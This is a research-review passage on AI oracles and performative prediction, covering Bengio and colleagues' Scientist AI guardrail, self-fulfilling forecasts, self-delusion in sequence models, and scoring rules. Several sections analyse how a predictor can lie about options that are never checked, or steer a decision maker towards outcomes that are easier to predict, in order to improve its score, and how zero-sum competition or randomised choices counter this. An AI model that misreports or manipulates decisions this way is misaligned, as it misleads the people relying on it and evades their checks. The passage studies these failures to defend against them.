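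The argument for R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If each of the 10,000 safety judgements had a 1% chance of being wrong, and all were independent, the chance of getting every one wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only meant to give a sense of scale.

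The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are independent. A single shared fault, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of predictors in a group had that fault, R would be at least 1%, and the bound would be of little use. Bengio and colleagues expect such patterns to be rare, and their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. But a shared fault could be just as damaging even if nothing resembling a goal caused it.

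The argument about C relies on consequence-invariance. If no training signal depends on the effects of released answers, nothing directly pushes training to concentrate on dangerous predictors. It might still do so by accident, if a property that training selects for happens to correlate with danger. Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among models with similar scores. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

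A simpler fallback argument doesn't need C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor is also safe in the limit. This argument still assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, and it doesn't cover the intermediate models produced during training.

Both arguments concern the posterior's risk estimates, so neither helps if the data are too poor for those estimates to reflect a hazard. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Their guarantee covers one predictor at a time, and they leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. The two oracles that push each other's profit forecasts up to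 about 10.4 illustrate why that case needs its own analysis.

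## Asking what would follow from each possible answer

Consequence-invariance restricts how a predictor learns, but it doesn't determine what the predictor should reply when people will read the reply and act on it. Fornasiere and colleagues address this by training only on given-answer questions, which ask how probable an event would be if a stated answer q were released. They credit the approach to *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, although that paper's counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in only one hypothetical case, where nobody reads its answer.

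A given-answer question involves two easily confused numbers. The first is q, the answer that people read, and the second is the predictor's reply, which describes what happens after they read q. If q is 6, the correct reply for the company is 7.8.

The Scientist AI's predictor gives probabilities for statements that are either true or false, so the company example here uses the statement "the company earns more than 7", with a baseline that is equally likely to be 4 or 8.

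| Answer released | Profit if baseline is 4 | Profit if baseline is 8 | Average profit | Chance of more than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 8 | 6 | 50% |
| 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 0% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 50% |
| 10.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 100% |

With a row for every possible q, this table would contain the correct reply to every given-answer question about the company's profit. It wouldn't rank the rows, so people with different goals could all use it. A publisher who wants the forecast to come true would release 10.5. Someone hoping to buy the shares cheaply would prefer 0, and the company's managers would like something well above 10.5. An investor who intends to keep the forecast private needs the top row. The ranking has to come from the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor that decides which answer, if any, to release.

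The replies can still influence the world, since whoever programs or runs the scaffold may use them to choose q. If the predictor put 3 in the bottom row instead of 10.5, the publisher would probably release something else. But the false entry wouldn't change what investors do when they read 10.5, so it would be an error, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward errors for having useful consequences.

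### From judging actions to judging answers

An earlier version of this idea concerned the actions of other systems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI agent acts and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail keeps many theories of how the world works, weighted by posterior probability. Averaging over them could hide a danger that only the true theory predicts, so it looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, the one with the largest product of weight and predicted harm.

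Suppose three theories have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they put the chance of harm at 1%, 2% and 40%. The weighted average is 9.1%. Multiplying each theory's weight by its chance of harm gives 0.5%, 0.6% and 8%. The third product is the largest, so the guardrail uses that theory's pessimistic estimate of 40%. Bengio and Cohen's group prove that, after enough independent observations from a fixed source, the estimate chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm, if the true theory was among the candidates. They also tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine that exploded if a reward was too large. The guardrail was very cautious, so there were few explosions but little reward.

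The question here includes the proposed action, just as a given-answer question includes q. But the action belongs to another system, and the guardrail's own estimates cannot affect the world.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the plan to a predictor that takes any question and candidate answer and returns a probability. The paper requires each query to have one correct probability, so the predictor cannot choose an answer for its effects. But it also acknowledges that several forecasts may each be correct if the predictor makes them, and then even a pure predictor would in effect be choosing which one comes true. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the 10%, 60% and 90% forecasts would each be correct if made.

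One remedy in the 2025 paper is to predict what would happen in a simulated world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This restores a single correct answer, but that answer describes a world where nobody reads what the AI says. Including a possible answer q in the question also leaves one correct reply, which describes what would happen if people read q.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

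Fornasiere and colleagues word their questions so that the real answer can differ from the supposed one, because the predictor could otherwise take a high q as a sign that the company is strong.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses the same mistake in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as large language models do. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

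The model predicts the expert's results perfectly, because the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about the prize, so it picks at random, say box 1. In the records, box 1 contained the prize every time the expert opened it. If the model treats its own choice like an entry in those records, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

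To see where the calculation goes wrong, write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that the model opens. If the model treats a as evidence, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ).

The last factor is the chance that the expert would have opened box a if the prize were in box θ. That factor is appropriate for the expert's choices, which depended on θ, but not for the model's, which didn't. Treating the choice as an intervention removes it, so

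P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

A second example shows that the delusion can survive bad news. A gambler can pull one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knows the best lever picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert without knowing the best lever starts by giving each lever a 20% chance. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The chance that lever 3 is the best should fall to

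(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 7.7%.

If the model counts its own pull as evidence, it also multiplies by the expert's 60% and 10% and gets 33%, so a losing pull makes the lever look better. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In two of the three runs where the model treated its pulls as evidence, it mostly pulled a wrong lever. In all three runs where it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

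The same mistake would distort the company table. Suppose an earlier forecaster knew whether the baseline was 4 or 8 and always announced it as the forecast. In the records, profit is then 5.2 after a forecast of 4 and 10.4 after a forecast of 8. A new predictor without access to the baseline will copy those figures into the table if it treats q as evidence. But releasing 4 without knowing the baseline leads to an average profit of 6.6, so the copied 5.2 is too low. Releasing 8 leads to an average of 9, so the copied 10.4 is too high.

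The records alone aren't enough to tell which calculation is right. If someone had waited for the player to open a box and then put the prize in it, the records would look identical, and opening box 1 really would guarantee a prize. Ortega and colleagues stress that a model needs the causal structure to evaluate an intervention. They add that the two calculations agree if nothing relevant is hidden. In Bengio and colleagues' main illustration from 2024, the system observes the full state in which the agent acts, so the distinction makes no difference.

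Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model out of self-delusion. The model picks an action, an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done, and the training adjusts the model towards the expert's choice. No learning signal passes back through the model's action. This method needs an expert who is available during training. Recordings of an expert don't show how the same situation would have continued after a different action, and the paper leaves training from recordings alone as an open problem.

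### A variable for every released answer

Bengio and colleagues (2026) give the fullest specification of how the Scientist AI should represent its own answers. The basic objects in this specification are statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each valid statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Hello!" isn't a valid statement, but the claim that a particular person said hello is. "The company earns more than 7" and "an analyst wrote that the company will earn more than 7" therefore name separate variables, and if the analyst wrote this, only the second statement is made true by it. Statements with different thresholds can together express a numerical forecast.

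A released answer can affect profits, so the model needs variables for released answers too. This could make the definition circular. Once there is a variable for the released probability that the company earns more than 7, someone can ask whether that probability will exceed one half. The answer to that question could also affect the world, so it needs its own variable, which people can ask about in turn. A complete list of statements would have to include statements about the answers to questions about each of its own entries.

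Bengio and colleagues avoid the circle by building the list in layers.

1. Start with a set of statements about the world, including statements about who said what.
2. Form every question that combines existing statements with "and" and "not".
3. For each question about how probable one such combination is given another, add statements describing the released answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without end, and collect all the statements.

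Every statement enters the list after a finite number of rounds, and the statements added in step 3 describe answers only to questions that already exist. A released answer is a probability with a fixed number of binary digits, and each digit has its own true-or-false statement. With two digits, a released probability of 0.75 means both digits are 1. One more digit records whether the system released an answer at all, so the model treats giving no answer as a separate case.

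The layers remove the circularity from the definitions, but in the world a forecast may still depend on the expected profit while the profit depends on the forecast. Breaking this loop in the model requires setting the released answer from outside the loop.

### What setting an answer can change

The specification also divides all variables into past and future. The past contains the training records, whatever determined which records the developers collected, the candidate causal models, and every variable that could have influenced a record. Everything else is future, including every answer that the current predictor might release. The specification allows only causal models in which those answers do not influence the training records.

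Setting a released answer can then change the probabilities of future events but not of past ones. If last year's sales are in the records, or influenced them, supposing that the system releases 10.5 can't raise the probability that those sales were good. But dividing variables into past and future doesn't determine which future events an answer can affect. Next year's weather is also a future variable, so only the causal model itself prevents a profit forecast from changing the weather.

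The boundary moves when developers train a new version on more records, because the first version's releases and the profits that followed may then be part of the past.

A given-answer question now has the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)).

Q is the predictor's own estimate, and Q̃ is what the system releases. The expression is the predictor's probability of y, given x, if the system released q as the probability of a given b. The event y can be different from the one being forecast. For example, someone could ask how a profit forecast of 0 would affect the chance of layoffs.

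Setting q to the special value "noprediction" gives the result of releasing nothing. The guardrail uses this as its baseline, comparing the odds of harm with and without the release. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and withholds the answer. If the chance of harm were 1% with no release (a figure chosen here for illustration), releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

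If a question sets only one answer, the system still releases all the others by its usual rule, so the answers can contradict each other. For example, a question might set the released chance of a profit above 7 to 100%, while the system still announces a 50% chance of a profit above 5. Investors would see two forecasts that can't both be right, and might ignore them. To ask what follows from a forecast of 10.5, the question has to set a whole group of related answers together. The formalism can do this, since its safety analysis sets every released answer at once.

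The last part of the rule concerns training, which may include simulations of the system releasing an answer and the consequences that follow. Bengio and colleagues require that no learning signal pass back through the released answer to the predictor. Ortega and colleagues' training method blocks a similar signal.

The bank example shows what this prevents. If the system publishes a probability p of a run and the true probability becomes f(p), the expected squared error is

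f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²,

and its slope as p changes is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the probability of a run once the forecast is published. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the bank. A published probability of 90% is self-consistent, so the first term is zero, and the second is 0.64 × (−0.8), or about −0.51. Raising p further would therefore reduce the error, so a signal passing through the published figure would push an already accurate forecast towards 100%. Blocking that signal removes the second term and leaves the forecast at 90%.

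### How much uniqueness guarantees

Bengio and colleagues claim that when released answers are treated as interventions, there is one correct posterior, and an answer need not be self-consistent. Any problem of choosing among self-consistent answers arises only later, when the scaffold decides what to release.

A given-answer question about a known causal model has a single definite reply. The bank has three self-consistent forecasts, but if the system releases 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%. There is a definite reply even when no answer is self-consistent. Suppose a card bears the sentence "the system will release a probability below one half for the sentence on this card". The sentence is true if the system releases 0.3 and false if it releases 0.7. No released probability matches the truth, but each one determines whether the sentence is true.

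The claim is less reassuring for plain questions, which don't fix q. Bengio and colleagues give the posterior as P₀(y | x, D), where P₀ is the prior and D is the data. This has one value as long as x and D together have a positive prior probability. But the released answer is one of the variables in the model, so the posterior for a plain question about profit is an average over the answers the system might release.

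Suppose the model gives equal probability to releases of 0, 6 and 10.5. The expected profit is then the average of 4.2, 7.8 and 10.5, which is 7.5. This is the only correct posterior average, but if the scaffold releases it, the company earns 8.7. If the model were instead certain that the system would release 10.5, the posterior average would be 10.5, and releasing it would make it true. In the bank example, the posterior is 90% if the model is certain that 90% will be released and 10% if it is certain that 10% will be, so the model's prior over releases determines which self-fulfilling forecast it gives.

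This matters because the specification isn't entirely consistent about which number the scaffold releases. In one definition, the scaffold looks for an answer that is at least roughly self-consistent, while a later definition uses the predictor's reply to the plain question. With the equal probabilities above, the company's forecast would be 10.5 under one definition and 7.5 under the other. A given-answer question doesn't depend on what the model predicts the system will release, because the intervention overrides that prediction.

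Bengio and colleagues also concede a formal gap. Their language as defined does not include expressions containing do(...), so the formula for the posterior covers observing a released answer but not setting one by intervention. They suggest treating an intervention as an observation of an extra variable that records how the outcome would respond. To do this properly, they would have to take causal mechanisms as basic objects and include the definition of a causal model in the layered construction, which they leave to later work.

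For a case like the company's, the gap looks easy to fill by replacing the rule for the released answer with the constant q in each candidate causal model, calculating the profit, and averaging the results using the models' posterior weights. This gives one number if each model's equations have exactly one solution.

Publishing the table itself is harder to handle, because the construction adds variables only for released answers to questions within the language, and given-answer questions are outside that language. If the scaffold publishes "a forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8", investors may well react to the 7.8, but the model as specified has no variable for that release.

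Finally, a unique reply can still be inaccurate. LawZero's account treats the effects of releasing a prediction as more causal chains for the predictor to model, no harder than the others, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating those effects accurately an open problem. The second view seems right, because different causal models can fit the same records and still predict different effects for answers the system has never released.

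Suppose the system had released the company's baseline as its forecast in every record, so profit was always 1.3 times the forecast. The true rule, 0.7 times the baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast, fits these records. So does a rule in which forecasts have no effect and every company earns 1.3 times its baseline. For the company with a baseline of exactly 6, the two rules and their weighted averages give the following profits.

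| Answer released | True rule | No-effect rule | Reply with equal weights | Reply with 90% on no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 7.44 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 9.15 | 8.07 |

All the columns agree at 6, the only forecast the system has ever released for a company like this one. For any other forecast, the answer depends on the prior weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and the no-effect rule is the shorter of the two. More records of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the rules, because both would fit them perfectly.

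## Learning and scoring predictions for answers that are never given

An oracle releases only one answer to each question, so only that answer's consequences can be recorded. When investors read a forecast of 6 and the company earns 7.8, this adds one point on the reaction function to the records but no information about forecasts of 0 or 10.5. If the system has always released the baseline, the records fit the true rule, the no-effect rule, and a third rule in which profit is 1.3 times the forecast and the baseline has no effect of its own. Under the third rule, a forecast of 0 would reduce the company's profit to 0. Heitzig assumes the oracle already has an estimate of what would follow each possible answer, so the set-valued oracle also needs these missing points.

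### What past answers reveal

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* asks when records are enough to recover

E(F | x, do(q)),

the expected outcome in circumstances x if the system released q. Records identify this quantity if every rule that fits them, and satisfies whatever the analyst is willing to assume, also agrees about the answers that the system never released.

One obstacle is confounding, where something missing from the records influenced both the answer and the outcome. The forecaster who secretly knew each company's baseline caused this problem, and recording the baseline fixes it. The other obstacle is a lack of positivity. Positivity means that, in each set of circumstances, every answer one wants to learn about has some chance of occurring in the data. Forecasts of 10 for strong companies don't show what a forecast of 10 would do for a weak one.

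Records from a deterministic oracle always face at least one of the two obstacles. The oracle gives the same answer in the same circumstances, so records that include everything it knew contain only one answer for each case. Records that leave something out may show different answers in apparently identical circumstances, but the missing information explains the difference and may also have affected the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that records from a deterministic predictor don't identify the effect of its predictions without further assumptions.

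They also use a simulation based on census data to show how badly this can go. Each person's simulated income depended on their characteristics and on the income that a deterministic model had predicted for them. A second model then learned from 200,000 records that included those predictions. It learned the third rule above, which attributes the whole pattern to the predictions, and it failed when a different predictor supplied them. A model trained without the old predictions did better.

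Leaving predictions out of the records is still unwise. A model that ignores the company's forecasts would learn to predict earnings of 7.8. If a new system released a forecast of 10.5 instead of 6, the squared error would be 7.29, the square of the forecast's effect (0.6) times the square of the change in the forecast (4.5). Under such a linear rule, anyone who doesn't know which forecasts people read can't avoid this error.

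The simplest remedy is to add a little randomness to the released answers. A random nudge is unrelated to the company's prospects, so any difference in profit that goes with it must be its effect. Small nudges were enough in the simulations, but they require many records, and the simulations had 200,000. Suppose profits vary by a standard deviation of 1 for unrelated reasons, and the system nudges each forecast by a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating the effect of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.06 would then take about 28,000 forecasts. Nudges ten times as large would cut that to about 280.

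Randomisation lets an analyst measure the effects only of answers that it could have produced. With random nudges of at most 1 around a forecast of 6, the analyst can't estimate the effect of a forecast of 0 without assuming that the reaction function keeps the same shape outside that range. Random erasures are even more limited, because they randomise whether people read the answer, not which answer they read.

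Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang describe two situations in which a deterministic predictor is enough to estimate a forecast's effect. In one, the predictor is more complicated than the world it describes. Suppose the oracle announces b + 0.02b² for a company with baseline b, and the analyst knows that the baseline's direct effect on profit is a straight line. The recorded profits follow 1.3b + 0.012b². The curved part can only have come from the forecast, so the forecast's effect is 0.012/0.02, or 0.6 per unit. But if the direct effect also included a slight curve of 0.01b², the same calculation would give 1.1, even though the true effect was still 0.6. The analyst couldn't detect this error from the records, because the calculation relies on assuming that the direct effect is a straight line.

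In the other situation, the predictor rounds its answers. If it rounds to the nearest 5, companies with baselines of 7.49 and 7.51 get forecasts of 5 and 10. The companies are almost identical but earn 8.24 and 11.26, so the extra 5 in the forecast must account for nearly all of the difference. This comparison is convincing near the cutoff, but applying it to other companies requires assuming that the forecast adds the same amount to earnings whatever the baseline.

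The paper advises recording every prediction and changing predictors in small steps, rather than relying on estimates for answers very different from any released before. Its results assume that a prediction about one person or company affects nobody else. A public oracle will often violate that assumption, since a favorable forecast for one company may draw investors away from its rivals.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner still count identification as an important obstacle in practice. They discuss an early warning system for dropouts. If the system works, students with a high predicted risk drop out more often than others because it has identified the right students, but the prediction itself reduces their risk because it gets them help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner want tests that can detect such effects without fully identifying them, and they mention later work that uses ideas from control theory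 to estimate the effects from users' repeated interactions with a platform.

### Lies that nobody will check

Even a predictor that has learned the whole reaction function may misreport it. If its predictions help determine which answer the scaffold releases, and its reward depends on what happens next, it can influence which of its predictions are checked.

Boeken and colleagues study this for a forecaster who gives a forecast for each option before somebody chooses an option. They focus on cases where the forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice. For an oracle, the options are the answers the scaffold might release, and the condition holds if the public sees the released answer but not the predictor's other replies.

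A set of forecasts is observationally correct if it is right about every option that has some chance of being taken after the forecasts are made. It is counterfactually correct if it is right about every option that has no chance of being taken at that point. A scoring rule is observationally proper if an observationally correct set of forecasts earns the best expected score, and strictly observationally proper if only such sets do. A scoring rule is counterfactually proper if it meets the same requirement for the options with no chance of being taken.

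Their main example adapts one that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. The true chances of success are 0.5 for the first option and 0.25 for the second, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first option taken and has an expected squared loss of

0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25.

Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.2 for the first option and stays honest about the second. The decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss is

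0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the decision maker's chance of success. Nobody can detect the lie by comparing forecasts with outcomes, because the only forecast with an observed outcome is honest. In this example, squared error is observationally strictly proper but not counterfactually proper.

The company can be harmed in the same way. Suppose its baseline is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and the scaffold can release a forecast of 0 or 6, choosing the one the predictor rates more likely to lead to a profit above 7. The honest replies are 0% for a release of 0 and 50% for a release of 6, so the scaffold releases 6 and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If the predictor instead replies 1% and 0%, the scaffold releases 0, the profit never exceeds 7, and the loss falls to 0.0001. The company's average profit falls from 7.8 to 4.2.

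The predictor gains from this lie only if someone scores it on what happens after it releases an answer. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, which rules out such scoring, but the training dataset still contains outcomes only for answers that someone gave.

Other ways of choosing can reward dishonesty even in the forecast for the chosen option. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, the decision maker takes the second option only if the forecast for the first is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. A forecaster who reports 0.4 for both gets the second option taken and has an expected loss of 0.21. That is higher than the loss from an honest forecast of the second option, but lower than the 0.25 from honest forecasts of both. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even observational propriety if designers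 don't know how the choice will depend on the forecasts.

Lying can still lower the expected loss when the decision maker occasionally tries each option. In a variation on that example, the decision maker picks at random a third of the time. Honest reports then have an expected loss of about 0.24, while reporting 0.4 for both options has an expected loss of about 0.22.

### Weighting the outcomes of random choices

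Economists and computer scientists faced this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the results of several possible decisions and someone then chooses one based on the final forecasts. Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets about the options not taken.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why that fails. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of being profitable according to the market's final forecasts. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's true chance is only 1/3. Experts are paid for improving on the previous forecast for the investment that the company chooses. If this expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind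 and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

The remedy has two parts. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being taken, and then divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had. Write P(a) for the chance of taking option a and S(a) for the expected score of the forecast for a. The expected weighted score is

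Σ P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = Σ S(a).

The chances cancel out, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing them. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the expected payoff is the same as it would be in a separate, properly scored market for every option.

In Boeken and colleagues' first example, an honest forecaster now has an expected weighted loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, whichever option the decision maker prefers. Falsely reporting 0.2 for the first option raises its part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.34 and the total to 0.5275, an increase of 0.09. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this kind to train simulated agents, so the method can serve as a training signal as well as a payment scheme.

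Chen and colleagues prove that strict propriety requires giving every option a nonzero chance. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts about all the options therefore can't always take the best one. Making bad choices rarer makes the scores more erratic, because the score for a rare choice is divided by a very small number. The trade-off for the honest forecaster in the example looks like this.

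| Chance of taking the worse option | Overall chance of success | Standard deviation of one weighted loss | Largest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.84 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 2.84 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 9.05 | 563 |

If the decision maker has a 1% chance of taking the worse option, the standard error of the average loss falls to 0.045, half the amount by which the lie raises that loss, only after about 4,000 questions, about 40 of which would end in the worse option. A training process would have to learn from scores with this much noise.

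This may be acceptable for two energy investments, but it seems much worse when the options are public answers. An oracle that forecasts bank runs can announce any whole percentage from 0 to 100. If the system sets aside 1% of its releases for the 100 answers it doesn't prefer, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being announced. One of those answers is that a run is certain, and in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, announcing it makes a run 94.6% likely. Testing the predictor on that answer would therefore mean risking a bank's ruin.

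A guardrail worsens the conflict because it relies on the predictor's estimates for the answers it withholds, which have no chance of release. If the predictor overestimates the harm from an answer, the system withholds it and nobody discovers the error. Underestimates are easier to discover, though possibly only after the answer has caused harm.

Other methods avoid random choices, but each has a drawback. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the part of the error that the forecaster is responsible for, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. This leaves out the variance that makes some options harder to predict. The decision maker can estimate this distance from several outcomes of the same situation. In the first example, the honest forecaster and the one who reports 0.2 would then both expect a loss of zero, so lying would bring no advantage but also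 no penalty.

A decision maker could also pay the forecaster a share of the gains from the decision. Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, a single expert paid this way will recommend the best option without the decision maker ever having to choose at random. But using this method with an oracle would require specifying what people value and giving the oracle a stake in the outcome, which oracle designers try to avoid.

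In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have experts forecast a noisy signal about an option, which the decision maker holds privately, and score them on that signal instead of the outcome. In their simulations, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the option is good and 1/3 if it is bad. An expert who gives an option a 25% chance of being good should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability 41.7%. The score doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision maker can always take the option that looks best.

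For the company, the signal might be a few investors' answers to a confidential survey about how they would react to a forecast of 0. Running the survey would cost far less than publishing that forecast. However, the approach depends on how accurate the signal is, and people may not react to a real forecast as they say they would.

### Making predictors compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson instead scores two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every option. After the decision maker takes an option and sees the outcome, each predictor's score is its accuracy on that option minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero.

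If one of two predictors steers the decision maker to an option that is easier to predict, both become more accurate. In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, moving from the first option to the second lowers each predictor's expected loss by 0.0625 if both forecast honestly. The difference between their losses stays at zero, so neither gains from the steering.

How the decision maker combines the forecasts also matters. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and takes the option that looks best. The main theorem says that, with at least two predictors, there is an equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts where no predictor could do better by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the truly best option and all the predictors are honest about it. They also have no reason to lie about the other options.

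The proof shows that whenever false reports lead to a worse decision, one predictor can outscore the other by changing its report, so the false reports are not stable. Suppose both predictors understate the first option at 0.2, so that the decision maker takes the second. If one of them reports the true 0.5 instead, the decision maker switches to the first option and the honest predictor beats the other by 0.09. Now suppose both are honest about the first option but overstate the second at 0.9. If one of them reports the true 0.25, the decision maker still takes the second option because of the other's 0.9, and the honest predictor wins by 0.4225.

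Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes, options and predictors alike, which is valuable because designers then don't have to say which outcomes are good. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The predictors have no reason to lie about the other options, but this is a weak guarantee. In the example, one predictor could report a 0% chance of success for the second option without being punished. To expose the error, its rival would have to forecast above 50% so that the second option is taken. The rival would then lose, because its forecast would be further from the true 25% than 0% is. Under a logarithmic score the rival would win, because the penalty for calling a possible outcome impossible is infinite, but less extreme errors could still go unpunished.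 The options not taken make up most of a given-answer oracle's reaction function, so this theorem guarantees much less about most of that function than about the answer the system releases.

The decision maker can make honesty strictly better everywhere by taking any option that the predictors disagree about. Real predictors always differ slightly, so this amounts to choosing at random. In a more practical method, the decision maker randomises only among options that would be acceptable if their true chances were known. Under some conditions on how it randomises, the predictors have to be honest about every option with a chance of being taken, and the decision maker ends up with the same probabilities as if it knew the truth. Unlike the weighting method, this never requires taking a catastrophic option, or in an oracle's case, announcing a certain bank run. The replies about the excluded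 answers remain unchecked, but the predictors can't gain by making a catastrophic answer look acceptable.

The theorems make the demanding assumption that every predictor knows the true chances. Suppose the true chances are 0.5 and 0.45, and one predictor knows both, while the other is right about the first option but sincerely believes that the second has a chance of only 0.1. If the better-informed predictor reports 0.51 for the second option, the decision maker takes that option, and the predictor outscores its rival by an average of 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12. An honest report would have given it no advantage. (This is a calculation from the scoring rule, not one of Hudson's examples.) Predictors with different information can therefore gain by steering the decision maker towards the options their rivals understand least.

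Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker favoured actions with higher expected utility according to the forecasts. Hudson let the learning signal pass through the forecast's effect on the decision, to create an incentive to manipulate. Networks trained this way without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's utility both kept improving.

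The competition had two versions. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, two different predictions competed, each produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Competition between different predictions removed this behaviour faster and more completely than competition between identical ones, possibly because it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

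Making a predictor compete against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the learning signal that passes through the decision, and Hudson notes that the two produce nearly identical updates. Designers who can block that signal, as Bengio and colleagues require, would gain little from adding competition. Competition should be more useful where they can't, for instance if a predictor has learned to search for high-scoring replies. The main experiments gave every action some chance of being taken. Hudson found no major change when only actions of above-median expected utility could be taken, but tests in such a small environment are weak evidence of how a capable predictor would handle answers that nobody will ever release.

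Competition changes what predictors gain from their replies, but it doesn't give them new evidence. If two predictors give equal weight to the true rule and the no-effect rule, both will reply that a forecast of 10.5 would lead to a profit of 9.15. That is wrong by 1.35, even though neither predictor has a reason to lie.

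## Choosing which answer to release

Suppose the estimates in the company's table are all correct. The scaffold still has to pick a row, and most forecasts stop being true once people read them. The obvious requirement is self-consistency:

q = f(q).

Bengio and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the predictor's own estimates:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

The answer q must equal the predictor's reply to the given-answer question about releasing q. Several answers may satisfy this condition, or none may.

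### When a self-consistent answer exists

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, gave the classic existence proof using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, a graph is enough. On a graph of f(q) against q, the two are equal along the diagonal. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't be below the diagonal at q = 0 or above it at q = 1, so a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts with several components.

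If the slope of f also stays below 1 in absolute value, there is only one self-consistent answer, and repeated correction leads to it. The company's slope is 0.6, so its forecasts always converge on 10.5.

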